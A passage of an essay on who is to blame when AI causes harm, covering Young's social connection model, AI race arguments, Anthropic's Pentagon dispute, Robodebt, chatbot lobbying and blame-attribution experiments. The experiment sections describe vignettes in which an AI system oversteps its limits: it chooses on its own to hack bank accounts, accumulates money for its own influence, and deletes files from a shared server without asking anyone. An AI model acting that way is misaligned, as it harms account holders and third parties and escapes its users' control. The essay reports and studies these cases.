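Chiang told Klein that capitalism "wants to reduce costs". This is the same figure of speech as saying that a model wants to escape, and it can be just as useful for prediction. But a market has no procedure for making decisions, so it is more like the crowd of shoppers than a company. People can call it unjust and demand that governments change it, but they can't sensibly feel that it ought to be ashamed.

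In her last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young considers what follows for the people inside an unjust structure. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The only flat Sandy can afford is far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. Then the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her two children face homelessness. Nobody she dealt with broke the law, and some were kind. Young thinks that Sandy has still suffered an injustice, but that it would be a mistake to look for the person who did it.

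In Young's "social connection model", everyone who contributes to such an outcome has a responsibility to join with others in changing it. This responsibility is not a form of blame. How much a person ought to do depends on how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together.

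In the case of the three pharmacy chains, the head of a large AI developer would have a large responsibility to act, because he has power over the pace of change and profits from it. The pharmacists have little power but a strong interest in the outcome, and their union lets them act together. A customer who bought the cheaper medicine has a small share of the responsibility, which she might meet by supporting a law on staffing. Young's model suits her case better than blame does, since it would be harsh to call her guilty for saving a few pounds.

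In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that someone who had a responsibility for the future and ignored it is to blame for ignoring it. Otherwise, the head of the developer could do nothing for ten years and always be responsible for the year ahead, but never be to blame for the year that has passed. Nussbaum must be right, because no one would have to act on a responsibility they could ignore without blame.

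A related complaint is that blaming the system excuses the people who profit from it. Hannah Arendt wrote about Germany after the war that where all are guilty, nobody is. An executive who says the market left him no choice is using the market to avoid blame, much as Chiang's managers use the algorithm. This complaint largely doesn't apply to Young. Unlike many people who say "it's the system," she still blames people who commit identifiable wrongs and asks more of those who benefit from the system.

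How far commercial pressure excuses anyone depends on what they would have lost by resisting it. A bank clerk who hands over the money at gunpoint is not to blame. A small company that would go bankrupt if it spent another month on testing has a much weaker excuse, because it is protecting itself by putting its customers in danger. A company with billions to spend can afford the extra testing, so it has hardly any excuse.

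Companies under similar pressure also behave differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The two compete for many of the same customers and researchers, so the market alone can't explain how they behave. One company each from the United States, China and Europe received a failing grade. Mistral, the European company, came last, although the European Union leads in regulating AI safety. These results make it hard to put all the blame on American capitalism, though all three are commercial companies.

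### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Developers are more likely to defend themselves by saying that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be them, than by saying that the market made them do it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined arguments that someone else would do it anyway in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. The paper begins with cases much like that of George, Williams's chemist, who is offered a weapons job that someone else would otherwise take.

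Glover separates this from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers at lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one of the hundred beans in every bowl. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. An engineer who is one of thousands working on a dangerous model can't excuse herself by saying her part was tiny.

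The excuse about replacement is harder to answer. If another bandit is waiting to take the same beans, a bandit who stays at home doesn't prevent the theft. Glover grants that this has force for anyone who judges acts by their results, although taking part can have further effects, such as making it easier for others to join in. The example of the two assassins shows that the excuse can't generally remove blame for a wrong. But a developer can instead use the argument to claim that building AI isn't wrong in the first place, because it makes the world safer.

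The existence of a bad competitor isn't enough to support that claim. George would fill an existing post, but a new AI company doesn't take another company's place, since the number of developers isn't fixed. Suppose four careless companies are building powerful AI and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. A fifth, much more careful company joins them. Its example makes the others somewhat safer, which lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but its arrival also makes them hurry, which raises the risk by 3. The risk therefore rises to 11 per cent.

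If everyone accepts the argument, they can create the race that each of them is worried about. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others. Some of its researchers later left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Each group had reasons to distrust the ones before it, but together they created a race between four companies.

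Another reply is that people who knowingly join in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if their participation changed nothing, as the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where the fires would have destroyed the city even if any one bomber crew had not taken part. But the crews shared a plan and rival companies do not, so Kutz's principle applies more easily to the employees of one reckless company than to the companies racing one another.

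### "Not a safe AI company"

Kutz signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the signatories include safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

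Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two main reasons for building such models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

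The argument about authoritarian powers, even if sound, shows only that somebody in a democracy should build AI, and OpenAI and Google would be doing so if Anthropic had never existed. The case for Anthropic in particular therefore rests on the Race to the Top. Amodei sets the right standard here, that the company should make the overall risk lower than it would be without it. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but nobody knows by how much, and his evidence for the benefit is largely his own account of recruitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

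A more specific charge is that Anthropic weakened its safety pledge in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic's stated reason, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on. He calls this an excuse and reads the new policy as a promise to put safety first only when Anthropic is in the lead.

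Anthropic's reason has some merit, because a pause that nobody else joins may achieve little. But the reason also weakens the argument for having Anthropic at all. The company is supposed to behave better than its rivals when that is expensive, and a promise that lapses when rivals press ahead gives the public little protection in those cases.

Soares also signed the statement, but he sounds less sure than his co-signatories. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under the name So8res, he says he doesn't confidently know whether being able to build a technology that threatens everyone more safely than the competition makes it moral to build it. He is confident that anyone who does build it must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

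Some of Anthropic's actions count in its favor by that test. Amodei has called for laws that would limit the speed at which AI builds better AI, let outside evaluators work inside the company, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It is much more doubtful that the company has done everything in its power. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of also lobbying to weaken safety bills and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages.

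If building such models is unjustified, Anthropic's detailed warnings make it more to blame than a company that sincerely never saw the danger. But rivals who build the same thing can read those warnings, so keeping quiet does little to reduce their blame. The signatories acknowledge that the rivals are racing too, and say they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That justifies accusing Anthropic of misleading people, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is more reckless than the others. Anthropic was also not among the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index.

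Good test results for Anthropic's models would not refute the charge of racing either. A haulage firm whose lorries pass every inspection can still be reckless if it makes its drivers race. If every Claude model passed every safety test, that would be a good reason to use Claude and some evidence that Anthropic trains its models carefully. But it would do little to show whether Anthropic should use those models to build much stronger ones as fast as it can, or whether one company should have so much power.

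Conversely, a company could stop racing and still sell a harmful product. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and paid too little attention to harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have already used Claude to commit fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government, and slowing down the next model would not help the victims.

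## Blaming governments that buy, use and permit AI

Governments set the rules for AI companies and also buy and use their products. Officials can be to blame for using a system badly on their own citizens, for buying one and using it wrongfully, or for knowingly letting companies keep selling a dangerous one.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits for the next six months. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and she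 would have to find her payslips to disprove the debt.

Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said, when he approved a settlement in 2021, that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Two mothers later told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving demands for payment.

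The commission, led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and blamed individuals for it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this had no basis in law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received a document saying that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet said it wouldn't. Holmes found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. He rejects this finding. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department operating the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that Campbell and eleven other current or former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total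 of 97 times.

Hardly anyone tried to blame the computer for Robodebt. The official excuse was that the system was nothing new, because staff had compared welfare and tax records for years. Holmes called this a falsehood. Staff used to make their own enquiries, often with employers, before they claimed a debt, but Robodebt left that work to the recipients. As a result, often no official had looked at a particular demand and thought it was right. This didn't leave a responsibility gap, because the people who designed and defended the scheme had decided to work that way.

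Robodebt used arithmetic rather than AI, so nobody could plausibly say it was too complicated to understand. If a trained model had picked out the same people, that excuse would have sounded better but been no more valid. Officials would still have had the lawyers' advice and would still have been demanding money without evidence that anyone owed it. A government also needs to take more care than a shop does, because someone on benefits can't choose another welfare office, while a customer who distrusts the pharmacy's chatbot can go elsewhere.

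### The two uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the American defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

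Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree. Amodei refused on the 26th, complaining that the department was threatening both to label Anthropic a security risk and to invoke emergency powers on the ground that its model was essential to security. The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced the "supply chain risk" label. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. The formal letter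 that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei read it as covering only Claude's use as a direct part of defence contracts.

According to a judge's summary in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic argued that Claude is not ready to be used safely for mass surveillance or in weapons that fire without a person's approval. This is a good reason to keep it out of such weapons, but an odd reason to refuse mass surveillance, since a model that watched everyone without making mistakes would be more frightening than one that made many. The better objection to mass surveillance is that it is wrong however well the model works.

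S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports the Pentagon's reply that it couldn't let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in an emergency. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not Amodei, and few people would want an aircraft manufacturer to decide which missions its planes may fly. A commander also has to know that a tool will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. In its memorandum, the department pointed out that Anthropic could alter the model and its safeguards, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic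 suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

All of this supports buying from another company, but it does much less to justify telling contractors to stop using Anthropic for work unrelated to the military. The phrase "any lawful use" also settles less than it appears to, because the government that wants to use the model has a large say in what is lawful. A new kind of surveillance may be lawful only because legislators haven't yet got round to forbidding it.

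The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin set aside one version of the label, finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another version, under a different law, by two to one. The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

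Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and 17 former officials supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as still open in November. By September, with the case unresolved, the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified work off Claude within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

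At the hearing, two of the judges treated AI's unpredictability as a reason to defer to Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." If she is right, that is also a reason not to let such a model choose whom to kill, as Anthropic had argued.

### What the developer still answers for

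An army that buys a model decides where to use it, who checks its output and whether to act on that output. If the army uses the model in a weapon after hearing that the model is unreliable, the officers and ministers who chose to do so are to blame for the model's mistakes, just as the artillery officer in Sparrow's example is responsible for stray shells.

But some developers work closely with the governments they supply. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that committed all four companies to building prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchanging information with the department as they did so. A company that adapts a model for picking targets knows what the customer wants it for, which a knife maker seldom does. The company is responsible for whether the model is good enough for that job, for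 telling the buyer how it fails, and for taking the job at all. If an officer lies to the company about the purpose or ignores its warnings, most of the blame shifts to the officer.

The developer's role also continues after delivery. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". The judges meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is equally a reason to hold any developer responsible for what later versions of its model do when soldiers use them.

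Contract limits reduce a developer's blame for the uses they forbid, provided the developer intends to enforce them. A ban that nobody checks reduces blame little more than the pharmacy's notice that answers may contain errors. Checking is difficult on a classified network, where the developer may have to rely on what contractors tell it. If an Anthropic executive did ask how Claude had been involved in the Maduro operation, the company was doing what a developer with sincere limits should do, and the Pentagon held it against the company.

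Limits on the use of AI don't prevent harm from the uses they allow. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise intercepted messages, the summary wrongly places a militia in a school, and an officer approves an air strike after reading it for a few seconds. A human approved the strike, much as the overworked pharmacist approved her 3,000 answers, so no ban on autonomous weapons applies. The developer would still have to show that it had warned the army about such errors and that the model was fit for summaries of this kind.

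One company's limits may not protect anyone either, if a rival will work without them. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) complains that OpenAI and xAI quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not. If so, Anthropic's refusal may have prevented no harm, though the company would still not be to blame for what its replacements help the government do.

### When failing to regulate is blameworthy

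In the pharmacy case, the government had set no rules for the chatbot. A government in that position is to blame if officials knew or should have known of a serious danger, had the power and a workable way to reduce it, and had no good reason to wait. It isn't to blame for every harm it could have prevented with a ban, because it can't foresee every product. A passer-by might be excused for doing nothing, but part of a government's job is to protect people from products they can't test for themselves.

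Legislators can no longer easily claim that they didn't know the risks chatbots pose to children. Axios' *AI+ Government* argues that Congress's failure to regulate social media set the stage for AI, so legislators have seen a similar problem before. Legislators elsewhere can read about the dangers in the text of Hawaii's chatbot law, the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026). They include children turning to chatbots in a crisis and features designed to keep them talking. The law also mentions a New Mexico jury that found Meta had endangered children, in a case that ended with an order to pay $375 million.

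Passing a weak law can be blameworthy too. In a letter opposing two Californian bills, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argues that they would make failing to protect children state policy. It asks whether toy manufacturers may cause "non-severe burns to children". In Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance similarly complains that legislators would feel they had fixed the problem. He may be right about how they would feel, but a weak law that makes a chatbot direct a suicidal teenager to a crisis line is better than nothing, and legislators can strengthen it later.

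A government that stops others from regulating AI needs a stronger defence than one that does nothing. Dispatches reports that after Congress declined to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, Trump tried to impose the ban by executive order in December 2025. By March 2026 he was accepting some national rules, including on child safety, but still trying to override the states. A president who removes a state's protection without providing a comparable one shares the blame for harm that the state's protection would have prevented.

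### Google and the chatbot bills

Company lobbying makes it harder to say whom to blame for a weak law. In March 2026 Transformer found that six state chatbot bills closely resembled one another and a new Oregon law, but with added exemptions for companies. Google publicly supported three of the bills. A campaigner at The Tech Oversight Project called this a "well-documented playbook" in which lobbyists supply the text. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions, so it is unknown who wrote the shared wording.

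Google's requests in Hawaii are public, because they are in the papers for a February hearing, *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Some of them match the law that the governor signed in July:

| What Google asked for | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| No lawsuits by private individuals under the law | None allowed |
| Cover only people with an account | Covers only people with an account |
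| Remind children that they are talking to AI every three hours, not every hour | Every hour, unless a notice stays on the screen |
| A year for companies to prepare | In force at once |

A match doesn't prove that Google caused the change, since others may have wanted it too. One of the biggest cuts clearly wasn't Google's idea. The original bill required companies to stop chatbots from simulating romance or emotional dependence with children. Google praised the restriction on romantic personas. The state's attorney general advised deleting the clause because it was vague and might violate free speech rights, and the final law doesn't contain it.

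Judging Google's request doesn't require showing that Google wrote the law. Google said the law should leave out people without accounts because companies can meet the requirements only when someone has logged in. That is a fair point about parental controls, but a chatbot can show a crisis line's number to anyone. Google's request, if granted as written, would have removed the legal duty to show that number to people using a chatbot as guests, and the final law doesn't impose that duty either.

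Lobbying is not wrong in itself. Companies know things about their products that legislators don't, and campaigners draft laws too, as EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* shows. A company is to blame when it misleads legislators or presses them to drop a protection it knows its customers need. It then can't defend itself by saying it obeyed the law, because it helped weaken that law. Companies can also influence legislators before anyone drafts a bill. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* argues that Google's proposals reserve a special regulator for the most advanced models and leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. If legislators accept that division, they may never discuss the pharmacy's chatbot.

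Small companies lobby as well, with less success. Aidgentic, which builds applications on other companies' models, told the Hawaii hearing that responsibility should lie with the developers, because a small business can't repair a flaw inside a model it doesn't own. The final law protects developers when a third party's companion chatbot breaks the rules. Aidgentic was right that a deployer can't repair the model, but a deployer can still add a filter or use the model for a different task.

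None of this excuses legislators, because they were able to refuse what companies asked for. Hawaii's legislators kept the hourly reminders and the immediate start against Google's wishes.

### The case for waiting

Legislators can reply that they were weighing one good against another, as voters elect them to do. Strict rules for children may force companies to check everyone's age, and Bagchi says there is no way to do that without invading people's privacy. Hawaii's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid making people hand over identity documents. NetChoice (2026), an industry group, argued that the bill's vague standards and reporting duties would burden smaller companies most. Chatbots also help people, including some who can't afford a lawyer or get an appointment with a doctor. Rules may also go out of date within a year as the products change.

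This reply is often good. A government that looked honestly at the evidence and decided to wait may be wrong without being to blame, just as a careful pharmacy chain may be blameless when its chatbot fails. But winning an election doesn't by itself clear a government of blame. Australia's government was elected, but its cabinet could not properly weigh the benefits of Robodebt against its illegality, because the proposal it received said no change in the law was needed. The people who bear the risk may also have little influence on the result, since children can't vote and people on benefits rarely employ lobbyists.

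A government can also reduce its uncertainty. From 2028, Hawaii's law will require companies to report how often their companion chatbots refer users to crisis services, which should give legislators a better idea of the size of the problem. A government that decides to wait and doesn't collect even this much information will find it harder each year to excuse itself by saying it didn't know.

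## How people divide blame between machines and companies in experiments

Psychologists give people short stories in which an AI system does harm and ask them to rate or divide the blame. The results help predict whom the public will blame, which governments, companies and courts have to deal with whether or not the public is right. They can't settle who deserves blame, because most people could be wrong about that.

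### 199 mock jurors

In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. The participants first learned a simplified legal test. Someone is at fault if they took less care than a reasonable person would have, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented lawsuits, in which a victim who had lost $100,000 sued both the user of an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it:

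- A fan used several programs, one of them AI, to fake recordings of an influencer crying that kidnappers had her. A scammer found the recordings online and played one to her husband, who paid. Nobody knows which program made that recording.
- A man with a kidney condition followed a diet plan that his friend had got from an AI system, and ignored its warning to see a doctor. He also took the friend's own advice to fast, and the fasting damaged his kidneys.
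- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trained the system on it, other users extracted long passages, and the author lost his book deal.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. It deleted files from a server he shared with a shopkeeper, who had ignored two emails recommending backups.

In the first phase, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Before the third and last division, participants learned how their percentages would turn into money.

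In the first phase, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of their cases, mostly when the company's product had contributed to the harm. Participants blamed the AI system in about 40 per cent of answers about the novel, 37 per cent of those about the deleted files, 16 per cent of those about the kidnapping and under 10 per cent of those about the diet.

One participant gave the system that deleted the files 65 per cent of the fault because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company. But the lack of a check is a reason to blame the company, which in the story could easily have made the system request approval. Another participant gave the same system 35 per cent but said it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

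Participants also said whether each party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. These answers predicted fairly well which party would get more of the fault, but were much worse at predicting how much. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more duty or ability to prevent the harm got at least as much fault 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. Two parties judged the same on all four questions got shares within ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of comparisons.

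### Where the machine's share went

Once participants could no longer blame the AI system, they had to assign its share to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. They measure it in two ways, which they illustrate with three participants who gave the same first answer about the novel: 10 per cent of the blame to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI system.

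The absolute measure assumes that the company should take over all 15 points, so any shortfall counts as leakage. The proportional measure assumes that the three remaining parties should keep the same shares relative to one another. Together they had 85 points, so dividing each share by 0.85 brings the total back to 100.

| | Author | Company | Editor | Leakage, absolute | Leakage, proportional |
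|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the company takes all 15 points | 10 | 55 | 35 | – | – |
| If everyone keeps their proportions | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – | – |
| First participant's new answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | None | None |
| Second participant's new answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 points | None, after rounding |
| Third participant's new answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 points | 17 points |

The third participant's answer is the strange one, because the company's share fell from 40 to 30 even though the only new information was that the AI system couldn't be at fault. The AI system also lost its 15 points, so the two lost 25 in total. Under a common American rule, which reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the change would cost the author $15,000.

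Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 usable answers. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these, or 73 per cent: to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure it leaked in 26 out of 95, or 27 per cent. (The other two answers had given the AI system all the fault, which left no proportions to keep.)

The higher figure includes people like the second participant, who may not have changed their mind about anyone. It counts as a failure only if the company ought to take on all the blame people had placed on its AI system. Nguyen and colleagues use that assumption as a benchmark but don't commit to it. Morally, the 15 points needn't go to anyone, because the total amount of blame isn't fixed.

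The 27 per cent is better evidence that some people blame the victim or the user instead when they can't blame the machine. But it amounts to only about 7 per cent of all the answers, because most people hadn't blamed the AI system. Also, no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list, so some people may just have changed their minds.

In the third phase, some participants learned of rules under which a small change in fault makes a big difference in money, such as a rule that a victim who is half at fault gets nothing. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned only of gradual rules. One participant lowered the victim's share of fault from 50 to 49 per cent and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 per cent, exactly enough to make it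 liable for the user's part as well. This participant justified the change by assuming that the company had led the editor to think the novel would be safe, which is not in the story.

### When the AI system chooses the crime

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants in Britain and the United States rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so that blaming one didn't require blaming another less. In their story, a man uses an AI system that hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. In one version he orders it to, and in another he asks it only to "generate money quickly" and it decides to hack the accounts. In a third he only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI system starts accumulating money to gain influence for itself.

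Two further versions add the developer. In the first, its tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the second, it had not tested the system properly, and Brown went shopping while the system worked unsupervised. The average ratings for blame were:

| Version of the story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
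| The user orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | – |
| The AI system chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | – |
| The AI system also chooses the goal | 49 | 73 | – |
| The user orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI system chooses hacking, and the developer had not tested properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed Brown much less when he hadn't chosen the crime, but whether he had chosen the goal made no further difference. Their ratings of how much each party had caused the losses followed the same pattern, although the AI system carried out the hacking every time.

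Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Participants gave a human who obeyed an order to hack the bank a blame score of 87, while an AI system that did the same got 47. A human who came up with the idea himself got 94, and an AI system that did so got 74. People were quite willing to blame the AI system, but they blamed a human more for the same act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to refuse, though they didn't measure this directly.

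The developer got more blame than anyone else when it was added to the story in which the AI system chose hacking. The AI system's rating hardly changed, but Brown's fell from 50 to 36, even though leaving the system unsupervised should have made him look worse. Perhaps adding a second human suspect reduces the blame on the first but not on the machine. The evidence for this is weak. Different people rated the two versions, the fall was only just statistically significant, and the analysis did not establish that Brown's rating fell by more than the AI system's. Only the earlier version mentioned his political campaign. A separate group read a version without the campaign or the developer and gave him 45, and the drop from that rating to 36 is smaller.

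The developer got about as much blame for failing to test properly as for ignoring its test results. The participants don't seem to have followed the strict view of culpable ignorance, on which a developer that knew of the danger should be easier to blame than one that never checked for it. However, the two stories also differed in how badly Brown behaved.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell to 28, although he had made the same request. A lawyer might be able to make a client look less guilty by listing all the components of an AI system.

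Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still blamed humans for what an autonomous system did. But the developer was careless in both stories, and the gap is supposed to arise when everybody has taken care. Even if people also blamed a careful developer, Matthias could reply that the blame was unjust.

### The worker next to the machine

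An employee who works with an AI system may get more blame than one who works with another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants in all. Participants read about a bank where a two-member team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no sign of which member was at fault. They rated the human employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person.

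The pattern held even when participants imagined being the employee. In one experiment, they gave themselves 56 points if their teammate was an AI system and 45 if it was a person. Nyilasy and colleagues found that the difference was associated with how independently people thought an AI system could act, but not with how much of a mind they thought it had. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, a step that makes it harder to pick out favourable results, but the effect appeared in all four experiments.

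The effect is unfair to the employee, because the machine's inability to bear blame doesn't make her own work worse. This effect may partly explain why people in a moral crumple zone get so much of the blame. The bank decided to pair her with the machine, so its managers are better candidates for blame.

This may differ from the low ratings for Brown because the AI system in that story explicitly decides by itself to hack the bank. The stories about the bank team don't specify who made the mistake, so people may assume that the human was in charge.

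Studies of vehicles partly fit this explanation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people considered accidents in which a human and an automated driver had both made mistakes, and they blamed the human more. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) reports that people blamed drivers more than those only using an autonomous vehicle, and shifted blame to other parties as the human became less involved. But in a 2021 study by Matija Franklin and colleagues, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested, so the explanation can't be complete.

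### Whether a humanlike AI system protects the company

Like Killoran and Park, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". A humanlike AI system would protect a company in this way only if people blamed the system more because it seems human, and blamed the company less as a result. But people could blame the system more without blaming the company any less.

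In 2018, Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti tested reactions to stories based on publicised AI failures. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people saw more wrongdoing by the AI system when a story described a moral violation, but no more by the organisation, programmers or users behind it. People will therefore condemn a machine, though they may still blame the company too. In a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues on who should pay when machines cause harm, respondents held both developers and users responsible and expected developers to pay more.

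*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that people hold a company less responsible when they see a mind in its AI. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about AI failures based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled a man's black friends as gorillas. They rated the AI system's capacity for things like planning and feeling, and divided responsibility for the failure. On average they gave the programmers 40 per cent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI system 8. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of mind was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI system and 3 fewer for the company. The programmers' and the government's shares didn't fall significantly.

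The shares had to total 100, however, so a larger share for the AI system meant a smaller one for someone else. The study also can't show whether seeing a mind in the AI system led people to blame it, since people who already wanted to blame it may have persuaded themselves that it had a mind. To test cause and effect, Joo ran experiments in which some participants read about an AI system with a name, an age, a dog and a favourite film. Joo concludes from these that seeing a mind in an AI system makes people more likely to blame it. This finding supports the first half of the worry, that people will blame the machine, more than the second, that they will spare the company.

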